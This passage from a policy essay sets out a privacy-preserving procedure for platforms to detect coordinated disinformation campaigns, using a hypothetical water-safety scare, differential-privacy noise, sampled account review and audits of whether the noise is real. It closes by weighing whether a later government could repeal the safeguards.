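Suppose the platform publishes noisy daily counts of posts about the city's water, with the budget of 1 for 30 days, and the contractor adds 1,000 posts a day. If the days vary independently, the added posts amount to 1.9 standard deviations on any one day, 3.3 over three days and 3.85 over four. With a published threshold of 3.7, the alarm goes off on the fourth day, so a contractor who knew the rule could avoid it by stopping after the third.

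Analysts first look for an innocent cause, such as a burst main. If they find none, they ask the platform to run a test on the roughly 10,000 accounts that posted about the water. The platform's software assigns each account to the phone it uses most and counts the accounts that share a phone with at least nine others. Nobody reads any of the accounts at this stage. One extra account could turn a group of nine into a group of ten, raising the count by ten. Hiding that change at an epsilon of 0.5 requires Laplace noise with a scale of 20, which stays within about 60 of zero 95% of the time, so a true count of 200 would still be unmistakable.

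Since campaign volunteers may share phones too, the analysts take both results to an independent reviewer, such as a judge or a member of the DSA regulator's staff. The reviewer lets the platform's investigators open only 20 of the 200 accounts, chosen at random.

If all 20 turn out to have false identities and the same operator, the investigators can be confident that most of the group is fake, though at the usual 95% level the 200 could still include about 26 real residents. This result is enough to publish a warning, but the platform has to check each account before removing it. If several of the 20 are real people who know each other, the inquiry stops, and those people are notified that someone read their accounts and why.

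Deciding when to publish is difficult. Roche told the Assemblée nationale that outside elections Viginum prefers to let an operation run to trace its source, but that it published quickly during the municipal campaign. A health scare should also count as urgent. The platform could announce on the sixth or seventh day that about 200 accounts on a few shared phones were behind many of the posts, without saying whether the water is safe, which a laboratory should determine.

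A fuller report would follow, giving the campaign's reach, the evidence, the number of accounts opened and the number cleared. The platform would then delete the groupings. The police would get evidence about the contractor only if they made a separate legal request, and that evidence would not include the other 9,800 accounts. Vetted researchers could check the conclusion later in a secure environment.

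The procedure depends on the alarm. If the contractor had used 50 accounts or built up slowly, the campaign would probably not have shown up in the totals, and the inquiry would have started only with a tip.

### Checking that the noise is real

Privacy noise is random, so nobody can tell from one published number whether the platform added any. The platform can publish its code and the noise level, but not the random draws, because anyone could subtract them and recover the original number.

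An auditor can test the system with invented data. Suppose the platform claims an epsilon of 0.5 for a count. The auditor creates one dataset in which 120 people shared a link and another in which 119 did, then runs the system 10,000 times on each. If the system adds the Laplace noise the platform claims, the published count exceeds 120 about 5,000 times for the first dataset and about 3,030 times for the second. The ratio is about 1.65, the most an epsilon of 0.5 allows. If the platform had halved the noise, the second number would be about 1,840 and the ratio about 2.7, which is over the limit.

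Such a test can catch a violation, but passing it doesn't prove there are none, because the auditor may not have tried the right pair of datasets. The platform could also recognise the test and comply with the rules only during testing, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests.

Outsiders can check the noise in some live releases by looking at counts whose true value must be zero, such as views of a link before anyone created it. If the platform publishes 10,000 such counts with noise that has a standard deviation of 10, the published values should have a standard deviation between about 9.9 and 10.1. This check requires no special access, though a dishonest platform could add proper noise only to those counts.

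Cryptography allows a stronger check on simple counts. The platform locks in its data and a secret random number. The auditor then supplies another random number, and the two numbers together determine the noise, so neither side can choose it. The platform then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it did the calculation correctly. The proof doesn't reveal the data or the noise. This is slower and more expensive than ordinary publication, but a few hundred daily counts should be manageable.

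None of these checks would have caught Facebook's missing American users, because they test the noise and not the data underneath.

### A later government could repeal the rules

Critics of monitoring can accept all these limits and still object that a government can repeal them and keep the system. Viginum's history partly supports this objection. Its limits are set by decree, which the government can change without a vote in parliament. Less than five years after the first decree, the government removed one limit and loosened another. It consulted CNIL and the Conseil d'Etat, and gave the ethics committee more power in exchange, but a later government could also weaken the committee by decree.

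Putting the limits in a statute would make them harder to change, except for a government with a majority, which could end oversight, notice and appeal with one vote. A more useful test is what a hostile government would find on its first day in office. Deleted posts would stay deleted, and data that the state never received would still be with the platform. Under Viginum's earlier rules, the new government would have found up to four months of public posts. Under the staged procedure, it would find published totals, a log of searches and a few closed cases.

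The government could then order the platform to hand over everything else, as it could without any monitoring program. But an order to a company is more visible than a search of the government's own database, and the company can challenge the order in court, though some companies will simply comply.

The objection is therefore strongest against archives the state holds, and much weaker against tests that run inside platforms and keep no data. But the new government would still inherit people who know how to find a coordinated group, and deletion rules don't cover that knowledge.
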